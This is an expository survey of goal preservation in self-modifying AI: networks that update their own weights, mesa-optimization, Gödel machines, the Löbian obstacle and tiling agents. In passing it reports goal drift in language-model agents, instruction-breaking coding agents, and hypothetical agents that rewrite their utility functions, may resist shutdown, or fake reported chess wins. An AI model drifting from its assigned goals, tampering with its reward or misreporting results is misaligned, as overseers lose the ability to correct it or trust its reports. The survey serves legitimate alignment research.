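# Reflective stability and goal preservation in networks that learn their own update rules

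## What it means for a self-changing system to keep its goals

A self-modifying system is a program that can change the parts of itself that determine its later behavior. The main theoretical question about such systems is whether their goals survive the changes. Researchers have mostly studied this question for hypothetical agents that have a written statement of their values and reason about each change before making it. Some neural networks now change their own weights (the numbers that determine how a network responds to an input) while they run, but most of them do not reason about the changes.

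One kind of self-changing system is an agent that reads its own source code and decides whether to replace it. Such agents were mainly theoretical for a long time, but Fan, He and colleagues (2026) built something close to one in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave an open language model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights. The model wrote code to edit them, tested the edited version on mathematics problems, and then submitted or withdrew the edit. Its best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had not seen.

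The other system is a network whose weights change with every token (a word or piece of a word) that it reads. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) built layers of this kind for language models in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*. A formula turns each token into a small adjustment to the layer's weights, and the layer then processes the token with the adjusted weights. No deliberation about the change is involved. Most language models in use have weights that stay largely fixed after release, as Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nested Learning*, which describes a model and its training as several learning problems, one inside another.

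### Updates and successors

An update rule is the procedure that turns a system's current parameters and new data into its next parameters. In the simplest layer of Sun and colleagues, the rule is one step of gradient descent, the standard method of shifting weights in the direction that lowers an error:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell(W_{t-1}; x_t)$$

Here $W_t$ stands for the layer's weights after token $x_t$, $\eta$ for the step size, and $\ell$ for the loss, the error that the step reduces. The loss measures how well a small model $f$ inside the layer can reconstruct one view of the token from another:

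$$\ell(W; x_t) = \lVert f(\theta_K x_t; W) - \theta_V x_t \rVert^2$$

The matrices $\theta_K$ and $\theta_V$ determine which information about the token ends up in the weights. No engineer picks their values. Ordinary training finds them, by adjusting the whole network until it predicts the next token well. There are therefore two loops. The inner loop changes $W$ as the network runs, and the outer loop is the slower training that shaped how the inner loop works. While the inner loop runs, $\theta_K$ and $\theta_V$ stay fixed, and $W$ starts afresh with each new sequence of text. (For speed, Sun and colleagues computed the gradients for 16 tokens at a time, all from the weights at the end of the previous batch.)

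A learned update rule is one whose own parameters come from training and not from a programmer. This is a matter of degree. Sun and colleagues wrote the gradient step by hand and let training choose what the step would store. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) describes a layer in which more of the rule depends on training:

$$M_t = \beta_t M_{t-1} + \eta_t G_t, \qquad W_t = \gamma_t W_{t-1} + M_t$$

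$G_t$ is the direction that lowers the loss, and $M_t$ is a running total of recent steps. The network predicts the step size $\eta_t$ and the two decay factors $\beta_t$ and $\gamma_t$ from the current token, so the text affects how far the weights move and how quickly older content fades. These predictions do not depend on the changing weights $W$, as they would in a self-referential network, where the weights produce their own updates. *VisionHOPE* (2026) traces this line of work from the learned optimizers of 2016 to self-referential weight matrices in 2022 and later memory systems that learn while processing input.

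In the theory of self-modifying agents, a successor is either the system that exists after a self-modification or a new system that the original one builds. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, treat both cases as the same problem. If an agent is part of the world it acts on, its future self is also part of that world, so keeping its own goals over time is not deeply different from building another agent that shares them.

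A feature of an agent is reflectively stable if the agent, when able to change itself, would choose to keep that feature. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* uses a stricter version, in which the agent must be willing to build *only* successors that share the feature. An agent that values nothing but paperclips meets this standard because it would build only other paperclip maximizers, which also shows that a stable goal need not be a good one. A satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected score clears a threshold, does not meet the standard. It would approve another satisficer, but it might also approve a maximizer, which can be expected to clear the threshold too. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) extends the definition to any property of an AI system, including its alignment with what people want, so the definition can apply to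 a language model that contains no written utility function.

The definition assumes that the system can choose what to keep. A layer that takes a gradient step after every token has no such choice, so it makes little sense to ask what it would prefer to keep. One can still measure whether a feature lasts across updates. Value drift is a change in a system's goals or dispositions over successive updates that no agent, inside or outside the system, chose.

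Tiling extends reflective stability to a chain of successors. An agent tiles if it approves successors that share its key properties, and those successors do the same. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) introduced the idea as a model of self-modification. The most direct formalization runs into the Löbian obstacle, a result in logic that prevents a consistent agent from trusting, in general, a successor that uses the same proof system. Other designs fail to tile for a simpler reason. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a quantilizer, an agent that limits the damage from a flawed goal by picking at random among, say, the top 1% of a trusted range of actions. This procedure gives the agent no reason to build the same restraint into its successor.

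A useful successor is usually more capable than the agent that made it. If the agent could work out the successor's every move in advance, it would have little need of the successor. Vingean reflection is reasoning about a successor whose actions one cannot predict because it is more capable. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to planning a drive to a new city and leaving the individual steps to one's later self. The encyclopedia entry *Vingean reflection* uses the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not foresee its moves against Kasparov, but they understood how it searched through possible games, which gave them good reason to believe it would play to win.

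### Three things called a goal

Much confusion about goal preservation comes from the word "goal", which can mean at least three different things. An explicit utility function is a written function that the agent uses to score outcomes when it chooses. A training objective is the quantity that training improves. A disposition is a stable tendency to make certain choices, which an observer can measure from behavior whether or not the system contains a written goal.

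*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that separates an agent's training objective, its disposition and any utility function it contains. Engineers train an agent to find its way through mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training happens to be red. When the engineers then put the agent in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may reliably go to the red objects. In that case, its training objective was to reach doors, but its disposition is to approach red things. If the agent is a network that maps images straight to moves, it may contain no utility function at all.

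The difference matters most when someone tries to change the agent's goal. Rewriting an explicit utility function changes the agent's next decision, but rewriting the maze agent's reward after training has no effect, because its moves no longer depend on the reward. To change the maze agent's disposition, someone has to change the network's weights or its input, and may not know in advance which change will work.

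The last possibility, a changed input, complicates any test for value drift. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told language models to maximize profit in a simulated stock market and put pressure on them to favor low emissions instead. They scored drift as

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{\text{Budget}_{\text{system}}^{(t)} - \text{Budget}_{\text{misaligned}}^{(t)}}{\text{Total Budget}^{(t)}}$$

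which gives 0 when all the money is in stocks that serve the assigned goal and 1 when all of it is in the others. Apart from GPT-4o-mini, an older model, every model they tested stayed at or near 0 for 30 steps. The researchers then had the stronger models take over from a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal. The takeover test used a single GPT-4o-mini run, so the size of the effect may not generalize, but no weight changed in any of these experiments. A shift in behavior is therefore weak evidence that a weight update has altered a disposition, unless the experimenter holds the context constant.

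The assigned goal in such experiments is a sentence in the prompt, and it competes with the model's existing tendencies. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents broke instructions much more often when the instructions went against strongly held values, such as security and privacy, than when the conflict was reversed. An agent's behavior can move toward its older tendencies while the written instruction stays unchanged.

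### Mesa-optimization and learned learning

Hubinger and colleagues coined the term mesa-optimization in 2019 for the case in which a trained model itself runs an optimization process. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. This definition depends on internal structure, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer even though it reliably keeps water in a bottle. The cap doesn't search for anything, and its designer did the optimizing. Training is also an optimizer, but the model it produces usually need not be one. If the model is one, it is called a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it searches with is called the mesa-objective.

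No programmer writes the mesa-objective. Training keeps whatever objective produced good results, and the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that the mesa-objective and the training objective only have to agree on the training data. A mesa-optimizer would resemble the agents of the theory in using an internal objective, but nobody can simply read that objective off the network.

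Why would training produce such a model? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy calculation. Let $P$ be the total optimization that training can apply, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. Let $N$ be the number of situations that each need a policy of their own, $x$ the amount of search the model does when it runs, and $f(x)$ what training must spend to obtain a model capable of that much search. Training has to spread the remainder over all $N$ situations, whereas the model can direct its whole search at the one in front of it. The best choice is

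$$x^* = \arg\max_x\; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

If $f$ is smooth and grows ever steeper, the maximum lies where $f'(x) = N$. Adding search at run time helps until one further bit of it requires $N$ bits of training, so more varied tasks favor models that search. *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls many of these assumptions questionable, and the calculation doesn't show what a searching model would search for. The paper also says that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. Researchers have since found that some small Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, carry out gradient descent on the examples in their input. They call these models mesa-optimizers too, though the objective in this case is a prediction error.

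When a network learns its own update rule, an outer loop fits parameters to data, and those parameters determine how an inner loop will fit other parameters to other data. By the 2019 definition, the inner loop of Sun and colleagues counts as an optimizer, since it searches possible values of $W$ to reduce an explicit loss. This does not mean the network has goals of its own. Sun and colleagues built the gradient step into the layer, so training did not discover it as a means to some end. More importantly, the loss measures only how well the weights reconstruct a token. It does not rank states of the world, and no term in it rewards keeping the loss, or the matrices that define it, unchanged. In a 2020 forum discussion, *matt botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, one participant made a similar point about an algorithm that updates its estimates of which option gives the most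 reward, saying that some inner searches are probably benign.

The network as a whole could still pursue some objective about the world. Hubinger and colleagues list memory among the features that make it easier for training to produce an internal optimizer, because a model that can store intermediate results can carry out longer computations. Weights that change during use are a form of memory. Whether a particular network also pursues an objective about the world is an empirical question that the presence of an inner loop does not settle. A more modest mismatch can occur without such an objective. The inner loop reduces reconstruction error, while the outer loop reduced prediction error during training, which tied the two together only on the kind of text it used. On very different text, a layer could keep reconstructing tokens well while the network's predictions got worse.

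### Four questions

Four questions help place any self-changing system between the agent that deliberates and the layer that follows a formula. What determines the next change? Is a goal written down anywhere in the system? Does the system evaluate the changed version of itself before making the change? What can't the system change?

In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, the model chooses each edit by reasoning, with up to 20 test runs and 200 code executions, and the software blocks gradients. In the layer by Sun and colleagues, a formula uses the current weights and the incoming token to determine the change, so whoever wrote the text partly determines it too. The theory rarely allows for this outside influence, since its agents select their own rewrites.

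Both systems have something in writing that looks like a goal. The experimenters give the 27-billion-parameter model written instructions to reduce a particular kind of failure without lowering accuracy, and to leave its weights alone if no edit achieves that. The model may follow these instructions well or badly. The layer has a loss function, which it follows exactly and which concerns only tokens.

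The layer takes its step without examining the result, whereas the language model can first run a paired test. This test gives the edited and unedited versions the same problems and random seeds, then measures the average difference in their grades. In a stricter version of the experiment, the software also tested the edit once on problems that the model could not inspect, and the model then withdrew in five of the first eight sessions. However, access to a test does not guarantee good judgment. A smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, ran 18 paired tests and still submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The tests also measured only mathematical accuracy, so an edit that changed the model's dispositions but left its mathematics intact could have passed.

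The inner loop of Sun and colleagues cannot change the matrices that define its loss, or the rest of the network. Fan and colleagues barred edits to the layers that read input and produce output, and edits that only rescale a whole block of weights. They also kept the model that does the editing unchanged throughout a session, so each edit affected only the test runs and the original model evaluated the result. An agent that can edit all of its code has no such fixed evaluator. It can rewrite the part that approves rewrites, and it then needs a reason to trust whatever will approve the next one.

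## Agents that must prove their successors are safe

An agent that can rewrite the part of itself that approves rewrites could require a mathematical proof that each change is an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a hypothetical program that works this way. In 2013, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied simpler agents with the same requirement and found that such an agent can have great difficulty approving any successor that reasons as it does, even an exact copy.

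### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with a program in two parts. One part acts in the world, for example by running an ordinary learning algorithm, and the other searches for proofs. The program also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function. Typically, the utility function is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

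$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\!\left[\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau)\;\Big|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine, $Env$ the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ the reward at time $\tau$, $T$ the end of the machine's life, and $\mu$ a probability distribution over how the environment reacts.

The proof searcher produces candidate rewrites, each paired with a proof. The machine carries out a rewrite only if the proof ends in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

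$$u(\text{switch to the new program}) > u(\text{keep running the old one})$$

Running the old program includes searching for further rewrites, so a candidate rewrite must have higher expected utility than waiting for a better one. Schmidhuber derives from this that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal given its utility function and axioms, provided the axioms are consistent. He argues that the same theorem covers later rewrites, because the value of switching includes everything the new program will do, including rewriting itself again.

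The machine can replace its utility function, but only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the old function. The same condition applies to every other part of the program, so the machine can remove any part if it proves that doing so would raise utility. If pressing a lever as fast as possible brings the most reward forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. It would still serve the original utility function, but it could no longer evaluate further changes.

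Proof search is slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries out short programs that generate proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If a useful proof program has $l$ instructions, drawn from a set of $K$, the search can take about $K^l$ times as long as running that program alone. For 20 instructions from a set of 10, the factor is $10^{20}$. The machine might prove that it should switch to a faster searcher, but it has to find that proof with the slow one. It must also pass over every improvement whose value it cannot prove. Schmidhuber answers that humans cannot do much in such cases either, which is hard to accept, since engineers constantly adopt improvements because they did well in tests.

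### The Löbian obstacle

Each of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's tiling agents (2013) has a goal $G$, which it either achieves or doesn't, and a formal theory $T$ in which it writes proofs. $T$ might be Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, or ZFC, a much stronger set theory on which most of mathematics rests. The agent takes an action $b$ only after finding a proof in $T$ that $b$ leads to $G$.

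Suppose such an agent, the parent, considers building a child that follows the same rule with the same theory. Write $\Box\varphi$ for the statement that $T$ proves $\varphi$. By reading the child's code, the parent can show that for every action $b$,

$$\text{the child does } b \;\rightarrow\; \Box(b \rightarrow G)$$

The parent wants to conclude that whatever the child does will achieve $G$. For that it needs one more step:

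$$\Box(b \rightarrow G) \;\rightarrow\; (b \rightarrow G)$$

This means that if $T$ proves an action will achieve the goal, then the action will achieve it. Anyone who trusts $T$ would readily accept this.

The parent needs this step because it cannot predict which action a more capable child will choose, and so cannot work through the child's proof itself. For the same reason, according to the encyclopedia entry *Vingean reflection*, tiling agents theory lets the parent refer to the child's actions only in general statements, such as statements about all of them.

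The general statement is where the trouble starts. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, then $T$ already proves $\varphi$. His theorem relies on three facts about any theory at least as strong as PA. If $T$ proves something, it also proves that it proves it. $T$ can apply "if A, then B" inside the box, so that $\Box(A \rightarrow B)$ and $\Box A$ give $\Box B$. And $T$ proves $\Box A \rightarrow \Box\Box A$. The argument also uses a self-referential sentence $L$, constructed so that $L$ is equivalent to $\Box L \rightarrow \varphi$. It then runs as follows, with every line a theorem of $T$:

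1. $L \rightarrow (\Box L \rightarrow \varphi)$, by the construction of $L$.
2. $\Box L \rightarrow \Box(\Box L \rightarrow \varphi)$, because $T$ proves that it proves line 1.
3. $\Box L \rightarrow (\Box\Box L \rightarrow \Box\varphi)$, by applying "if, then" inside the box.
4. $\Box L \rightarrow \Box\varphi$, because $\Box L$ already gives $\Box\Box L$.
5. $\Box L \rightarrow \varphi$, from line 4 and the assumption $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$.
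6. $L$, because line 5 is exactly what $L$ is equivalent to.
7. $\Box L$, because $T$ has just proved $L$.
8. $\varphi$, from lines 5 and 7.

The argument works for any sentence $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ is "$b$ leads to $G$", a parent that trusts $T$ in this way can prove $\varphi$ for any action $b$, so its safety check no longer excludes anything. If $\varphi$ is "0 = 1", then $T$ is inconsistent and proves everything. So a consistent parent that uses $T$ cannot have a general assurance that what $T$ proves is true.

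*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes the same obstacle in a design closer to the Gödel machine. The agent has a safe default action and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. It accepts a suggestion only if it comes with a proof that the alternative has at least as much expected utility as the default. A human designer can see that this is safe, because the agent either takes the default or does something provably no worse. But the designer's argument assumes that what $T$ proves is true, so the agent cannot use the same argument to justify a successor of the same design.

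They conclude that the obstacle applies to Gödel machines too. A Gödel machine cannot prove that its own theory is consistent, so it cannot prove that a successor that checks proofs with that theory is safe. It also has trouble proving that a rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is. It cannot rule out that its theory contains a contradiction, which would let the unchanged machine verify any action, including the best one. The lever example shows that this second difficulty has exceptions. If pressing the lever brings the highest reward possible, any delay loses reward, whatever the unchanged machine might later prove.

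### Three generations

The simplest remedy is for each agent to use a stronger theory than its successor. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus axioms stating that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, and let $T_2$ extend $T_1$ in the same way. A grandparent that uses $T_2$ can approve a parent that uses $T_1$, which can approve a child that uses $T_0$. The child has no axioms stating that whatever ZFC proves is true, so it cannot use this argument to approve another agent that uses ZFC. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, an agent that starts with $T_7$ can rewrite itself only seven times.

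Starting with infinitely many levels doesn't help, because an agent whose theory includes every $T_n$ must still choose a particular $n$ for its successor, and the level drops with each generation after that. Each generation can also prove less mathematics than the one before. For example, in the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut, and the player always wins eventually. If $T_0$ is PA, $T_1$ can prove this for all hydras, but $T_0$ can prove it only for any particular hydra.

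### Waterfalls and the button that nobody presses

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described a sequence of theories, known as Marcello's waterfall after Marcello Herreshoff, in which the numbering goes up and so never runs out. In its basic form, each $T_n$ consists of PA and axioms stating that whatever $T_{n+1}$ proves is true. Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, reports a proof that exactly one sequence fits this definition, despite the apparent circularity of defining each theory by the next.

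The basic form is inconsistent. $T_0$ can work out that any proof in $T_0$ becomes a proof in $T_1$ if one adds 1 to every index. Since $T_0$ has axioms stating that $T_1$'s theorems are true, it can conclude that its own theorems are true, and Löb's theorem applies again. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff prevented this by attaching a condition to the axioms:

$$\psi(n) \rightarrow (\Box_{n+1}\varphi \rightarrow \varphi)$$

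Here $\Box_{n+1}$ means "provable in $T_{n+1}$", and $\psi(n)$ is the statement that $n$ does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. For any particular $n$, the theory can verify $\psi(n)$ by a mechanical check, so it can use the axiom. But it cannot prove $\psi(n)$ for all $n$, since that would prove ZFC consistent, and PA is too weak for that. Without the general statement, it cannot shift all the indices.

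These theories are consistent, but they also prove that ZFC is inconsistent, which is almost certainly false. This degree of trust in a successor can also ruin an agent's plans, as Fallenstein and Soares show with the procrastination paradox. An agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or leave itself unchanged and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button.

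Each agent in Marcello's waterfall can prove that the button will eventually be pressed, but it never is. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky reports a general theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If every theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves that everything the next theory proves is true, then all of them have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model contains extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary whole number. In such a model, an agent can press the button at a step with one of these extra numbers, but a clock that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on never reaches that step.

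An agent that uses plain ZFC cannot trust its successor's proof, so it cannot justify waiting and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. They also argue that the paradox doesn't depend on formal proof, since the agent's reasoning requires only enough trust in its future self. Paul Christiano and others had developed a system that used probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but it procrastinated in almost the same way.

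One way to avoid both problems is to trust the successor with less. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a modified waterfall that came out of a MIRI workshop in December 2013:

$$T_n = \text{PA} + \big(\psi(n) \rightarrow \text{Con}(T_{n+1})\big)$$

$\text{Con}(T_{n+1})$ means only that $T_{n+1}$ is free of contradictions. If ZFC is consistent, everything these theories prove is true, and each still proves that the next one is consistent. That consistency proof is enough for goals of the form "at every time $t$, the world has not been destroyed", provided that a computer could check the condition for each $t$. If a successor proved such a claim and the claim were false, it would fail at some particular time. The successor's theory could prove that failure by direct calculation and would then contradict itself. The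 parent has proved that the successor's theory is consistent, so the claim must be true.

The same argument doesn't work for "the button will be pressed at some time". If that claim is false, no single moment refutes it, so a consistent theory can prove it anyway. Agents that use the consistency waterfall don't accept their successors' proofs that something will eventually happen, so they don't procrastinate. Each theory in the waterfall proves a little more than the next, but Fallenstein shows that from some point on they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of mathematical strength.

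A goal that only forbids disasters is limiting, and Fallenstein and Soares extended the method to agents that weigh rewards over time. Suppose the utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies it by a discount factor $\gamma_t$, where the factors add up to a finite total. Let $a_t$ be the expected utility at step $t$ if the agent makes the change, and $d_t$ the expected utility if it takes its default action. Then the change is at least as good as the default exactly when, for all $M$ and $N$,

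$$\sum_{t=0}^{M}\gamma_t\, a_t + \sum_{t=M+1}^{\infty}\gamma_t \;\ge\; \sum_{t=0}^{N}\gamma_t\, d_t$$

The second sum is calculated as if the change gives perfect results after step $M$. If the change is worse, the inequality must fail for some finite $M$ and $N$, and a calculation can reveal the failure. The claim therefore has the form that the consistency waterfall can handle, as long as the quantities are computable. An agent that doesn't care when the button gets pressed has no such discount factors, so it still cannot use this method.

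*Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) shows a limit to how much further anyone can strengthen the waterfall. The limit involves 2-consistency, a stronger condition than consistency. If a computer can list a sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories, at least one of them cannot prove that the next is 2-consistent.

The other known way to avoid both problems is parametric polymorphism, which also comes from the 2013 paper and lets every generation keep the same theory. The theory contains a symbol $\kappa$ for a whole number about which it says almost nothing. Its special axiom is

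$$\kappa > 0 \;\rightarrow\; \big(\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi[\kappa - 1]\big)$$

where $\varphi[\kappa - 1]$ is $\varphi$ with every $\kappa$ reduced by one. If a child proves that an action is safe for $\kappa$ steps, the parent can conclude that it is safe for $\kappa - 1$ steps. The axiom demands nothing when $\kappa$ is 0. If all the axioms are true when $\kappa$ is $n$, then everything the theory proves is true there, which is all that the special axiom demands when $\kappa$ is $n + 1$. By induction, $\kappa$ can be as large as one likes, so the chain of successors can be as long as one likes. The drawback is that nobody has a good account of what an agent would believe about the world if it believed something about $\kappa$.

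### Trust beyond the next rewrite

Logicians can therefore get past both the obstacle and the paradox, at least in restricted cases, but Vingean reflection involves more than that. In their 2015 report *Vingean reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares describe the aim as ensuring that an agent reasons reliably about its future versions, even when they are far more intelligent than the agent. A proof in a fixed theory is one model of such reasoning, but it leaves out several situations in which an agent would need to rely on its own thinking.

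A summary of open problems from a later MIRI workshop, also titled *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of an agent that runs out of memory and writes a difficult theorem in a notebook. A week later it needs the theorem and finds the note. It knows it must have proved the theorem, but for Löbian reasons it cannot conclude that the theorem is true. Nik Weaver proposed that the agent should act on "this is provable", or on "it is provable that this is provable", just as it would act on the statement itself. This lets the agent use the notebook but doesn't remove the original obstacle.

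In another example, an agent with a strict safety rule may prefer to destroy itself because it cannot prove that its future self will be safe. Agents that use a waterfall, a sequence of theories, avoid this by making a small change to their own software each time so that they always hand over to the next theory. It is odd that an agent must keep rewriting itself just to go on trusting itself. Parametric polymorphism removes this requirement, but Yudkowsky objected that the agent still trusts its future self only because that self is in the future.

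The summary also describes an agent that faces a hard decision and sees a copy of itself, in the same situation, take a certain action. The copy acts only on proofs, so it seems that the agent could save effort by taking the same action, but none of the designs allows this. One commenter thought the designs were right, because otherwise, if someone told the agent that it was about to take some action, it would infer that the action was safe and take it, even if it was terrible. The author then added the condition that the copy must have made the decision on its own. The button agent fails because it lacks a similar condition. It relies on a series of future selves, none of which ever presses the button.

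### Is proof the right standard?

In a forum exchange over a post called "The inefficiency of theoretical discovery", critics of this research argued that proof is the wrong standard for practical self-change. Practical systems improve by trial and measurement, and Schmidhuber's own work supports the criticism. Before the Gödel machine, he and his colleagues built self-modifying learners that used the success-story algorithm to undo any change that was not followed by faster reward. Schmidhuber considers this method much less powerful in theory than the Gödel machine, but it solved a complex task in an environment that the learner could only partly observe. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a more recent coding agent, also uses tests instead of proofs.

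The reply in the exchange was that a very long series of rewrites requires extreme confidence in each one. If each rewrite has an independent probability $p$ of corrupting the goal, the goal survives $n$ rewrites with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a 99% chance of surviving a billion rewrites, $p$ can be no higher than about $10^{-11}$. Establishing a failure rate that low for a single rewrite by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 billion runs without a failure, whereas a single proof about the code could establish it.

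The reply is convincing for an agent that makes a billion unchecked, irreversible changes. It is weaker when people can inspect each change and restore an earlier version. The assumption of independent failures also makes proof look more reliable than it is. Many proofs can share an axiom about the environment, and if that axiom is wrong, all of them may fail at once. Schmidhuber himself notes that physical hardware makes errors, so a theorem holds on a real machine only with some probability.

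The researchers who worked on these agents mostly didn't expect real AI systems to run on formal logic. Fallenstein and Soares call it a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world but a natural one for reasoning about source code. In comments published by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, a MIRI researcher wrote that practical advanced systems would almost certainly not be based on logic. The researcher still expected them to face a related problem, because they too would have to manage uncertainty about conclusions they lacked the means to deduce. The Löbian obstacle does not, however, apply to agents that use probabilities to maximize expected utility, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling results for such agents.

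Proof has meanwhile become more practical for narrow questions about code. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that accepts changes to itself only with a proof that existing programs will still give the same results. A language model can propose both the change and the proof, since a small trusted checker verifies the proof. One accepted change gives a meaning to expressions that begin with a number, so that `(2 3 4)` evaluates to 24, while `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. The interpreter rejects a change that would double every numerical result. The system can even change its rules for accepting changes, with approval from one level up, but it has no control over the proof checker. The checker never has to certify itself, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. However, the proofs cover only how the interpreter behaves,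 and nobody has a comparable specification for what makes a successor's goals good.

The derivation of the Löbian obstacle assumes that the agent writes proofs in a theory $T$, that $T$ can express a goal $G$, and that the agent at some point approves or rejects a successor. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, a language model edited its own weights but relied on test scores instead of proofs. The layer that Sun and colleagues built has no such theory, goal or approval step. Neither system needs a proof before it changes itself, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop the change, but the system's goals also lack the protection that a proof requirement would give them.

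## Agents that weigh self-modification by expected utility

An agent that has no proof can still decide whether to change itself by estimating how well things will go if it does. It has to score the future with either its current utility function or the one it will have after the change. It also has to predict its own later actions, and that prediction may or may not account for how the change will affect them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues analyzed three combinations of these choices and found that only one gives an agent a reason to keep its goal.

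### Three ways to score a rewrite

In their model, every action has one part that affects the world and another that sets the utility function the agent will use at the next step. An agent can keep its current utility function by selecting it again. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Because of a bug, the agent can type a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1, the highest possible score.

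Let $u_t$ be the current utility function and $u_{t+1}$ the next one. Let $\pi$ be the agent's current policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, and $\pi_{t+1}$ the policy it will have after this action. The three agents value an action as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{hedonistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\big[u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}\big]\\
Q^{\text{ignorant}} &= \mathbb{E}\big[u_{t} + \gamma V^{\pi}\big]\\
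Q^{\text{realistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\big[u_{t} + \gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}\big]
\end{aligned}$$

$V$ is the value of everything that follows, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step, while the other two agents use their current utility function throughout.

To illustrate the difference with made-up numbers, suppose that careful play earns an average of 0.6 per step. After the rewrite, the agent no longer cares which moves it makes and averages 0.1 by the original function. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a constant $r$ per step is worth $10r$. The agent makes a good move now in either case and decides only whether to add the command.

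| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects to act on | Leave the function alone | Rewrite it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | its future function | its current policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its current function | its current policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | its current function | its future policy | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its utility function to give every step the top score. Everitt and colleagues note that a version that correctly predicts its future behavior does the same. Such an agent may then care only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop, or it may not mind being shut down.

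The ignorant agent is indifferent between the options because it expects to keep playing well whatever it does to itself. It might type the command by accident, or a robot of this kind might damage its own circuits. Designers are likely to build such an agent if they picture it as separate from the world it acts on.

The realistic agent earns 0.6 for the current move, but it expects only 0.1 per step after a rewrite, so the later steps add 0.9. The total of 1.5 is far below 6, so the agent leaves the function alone. Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. The agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, so if a new policy would do worse after some observation, the agent counts that loss in advance and rejects the policy. The guarantee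 covers only situations that the agent can reach.

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that, under some usual assumptions, agents will not choose to modify their utility functions. Everitt and colleagues point out that the result shows only that some optimal policy makes no modifications, which is also true of ignorant agents. Their theorem covers every optimal policy, so it holds however the agent breaks ties.

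The theorem assumes that neither the agent's utility nor its beliefs about the world depend on its past self-modifications. This assumption fails if, for example, someone can read the agent's code and will pay it to adopt a different goal. The theorem also doesn't rule out other kinds of cheating. A realistic chess agent keeps its utility function, but it might alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

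Everitt and colleagues define a policy as a rule that maps the agent's whole history to its next action. A standard learning algorithm that changes its estimates with experience still follows one such rule, so they don't count its learning as self-modification. By this reasoning, Sun and colleagues' layer doesn't modify itself either, because a fixed procedure determines all its weight changes from the text. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that such changes will preserve a disposition.

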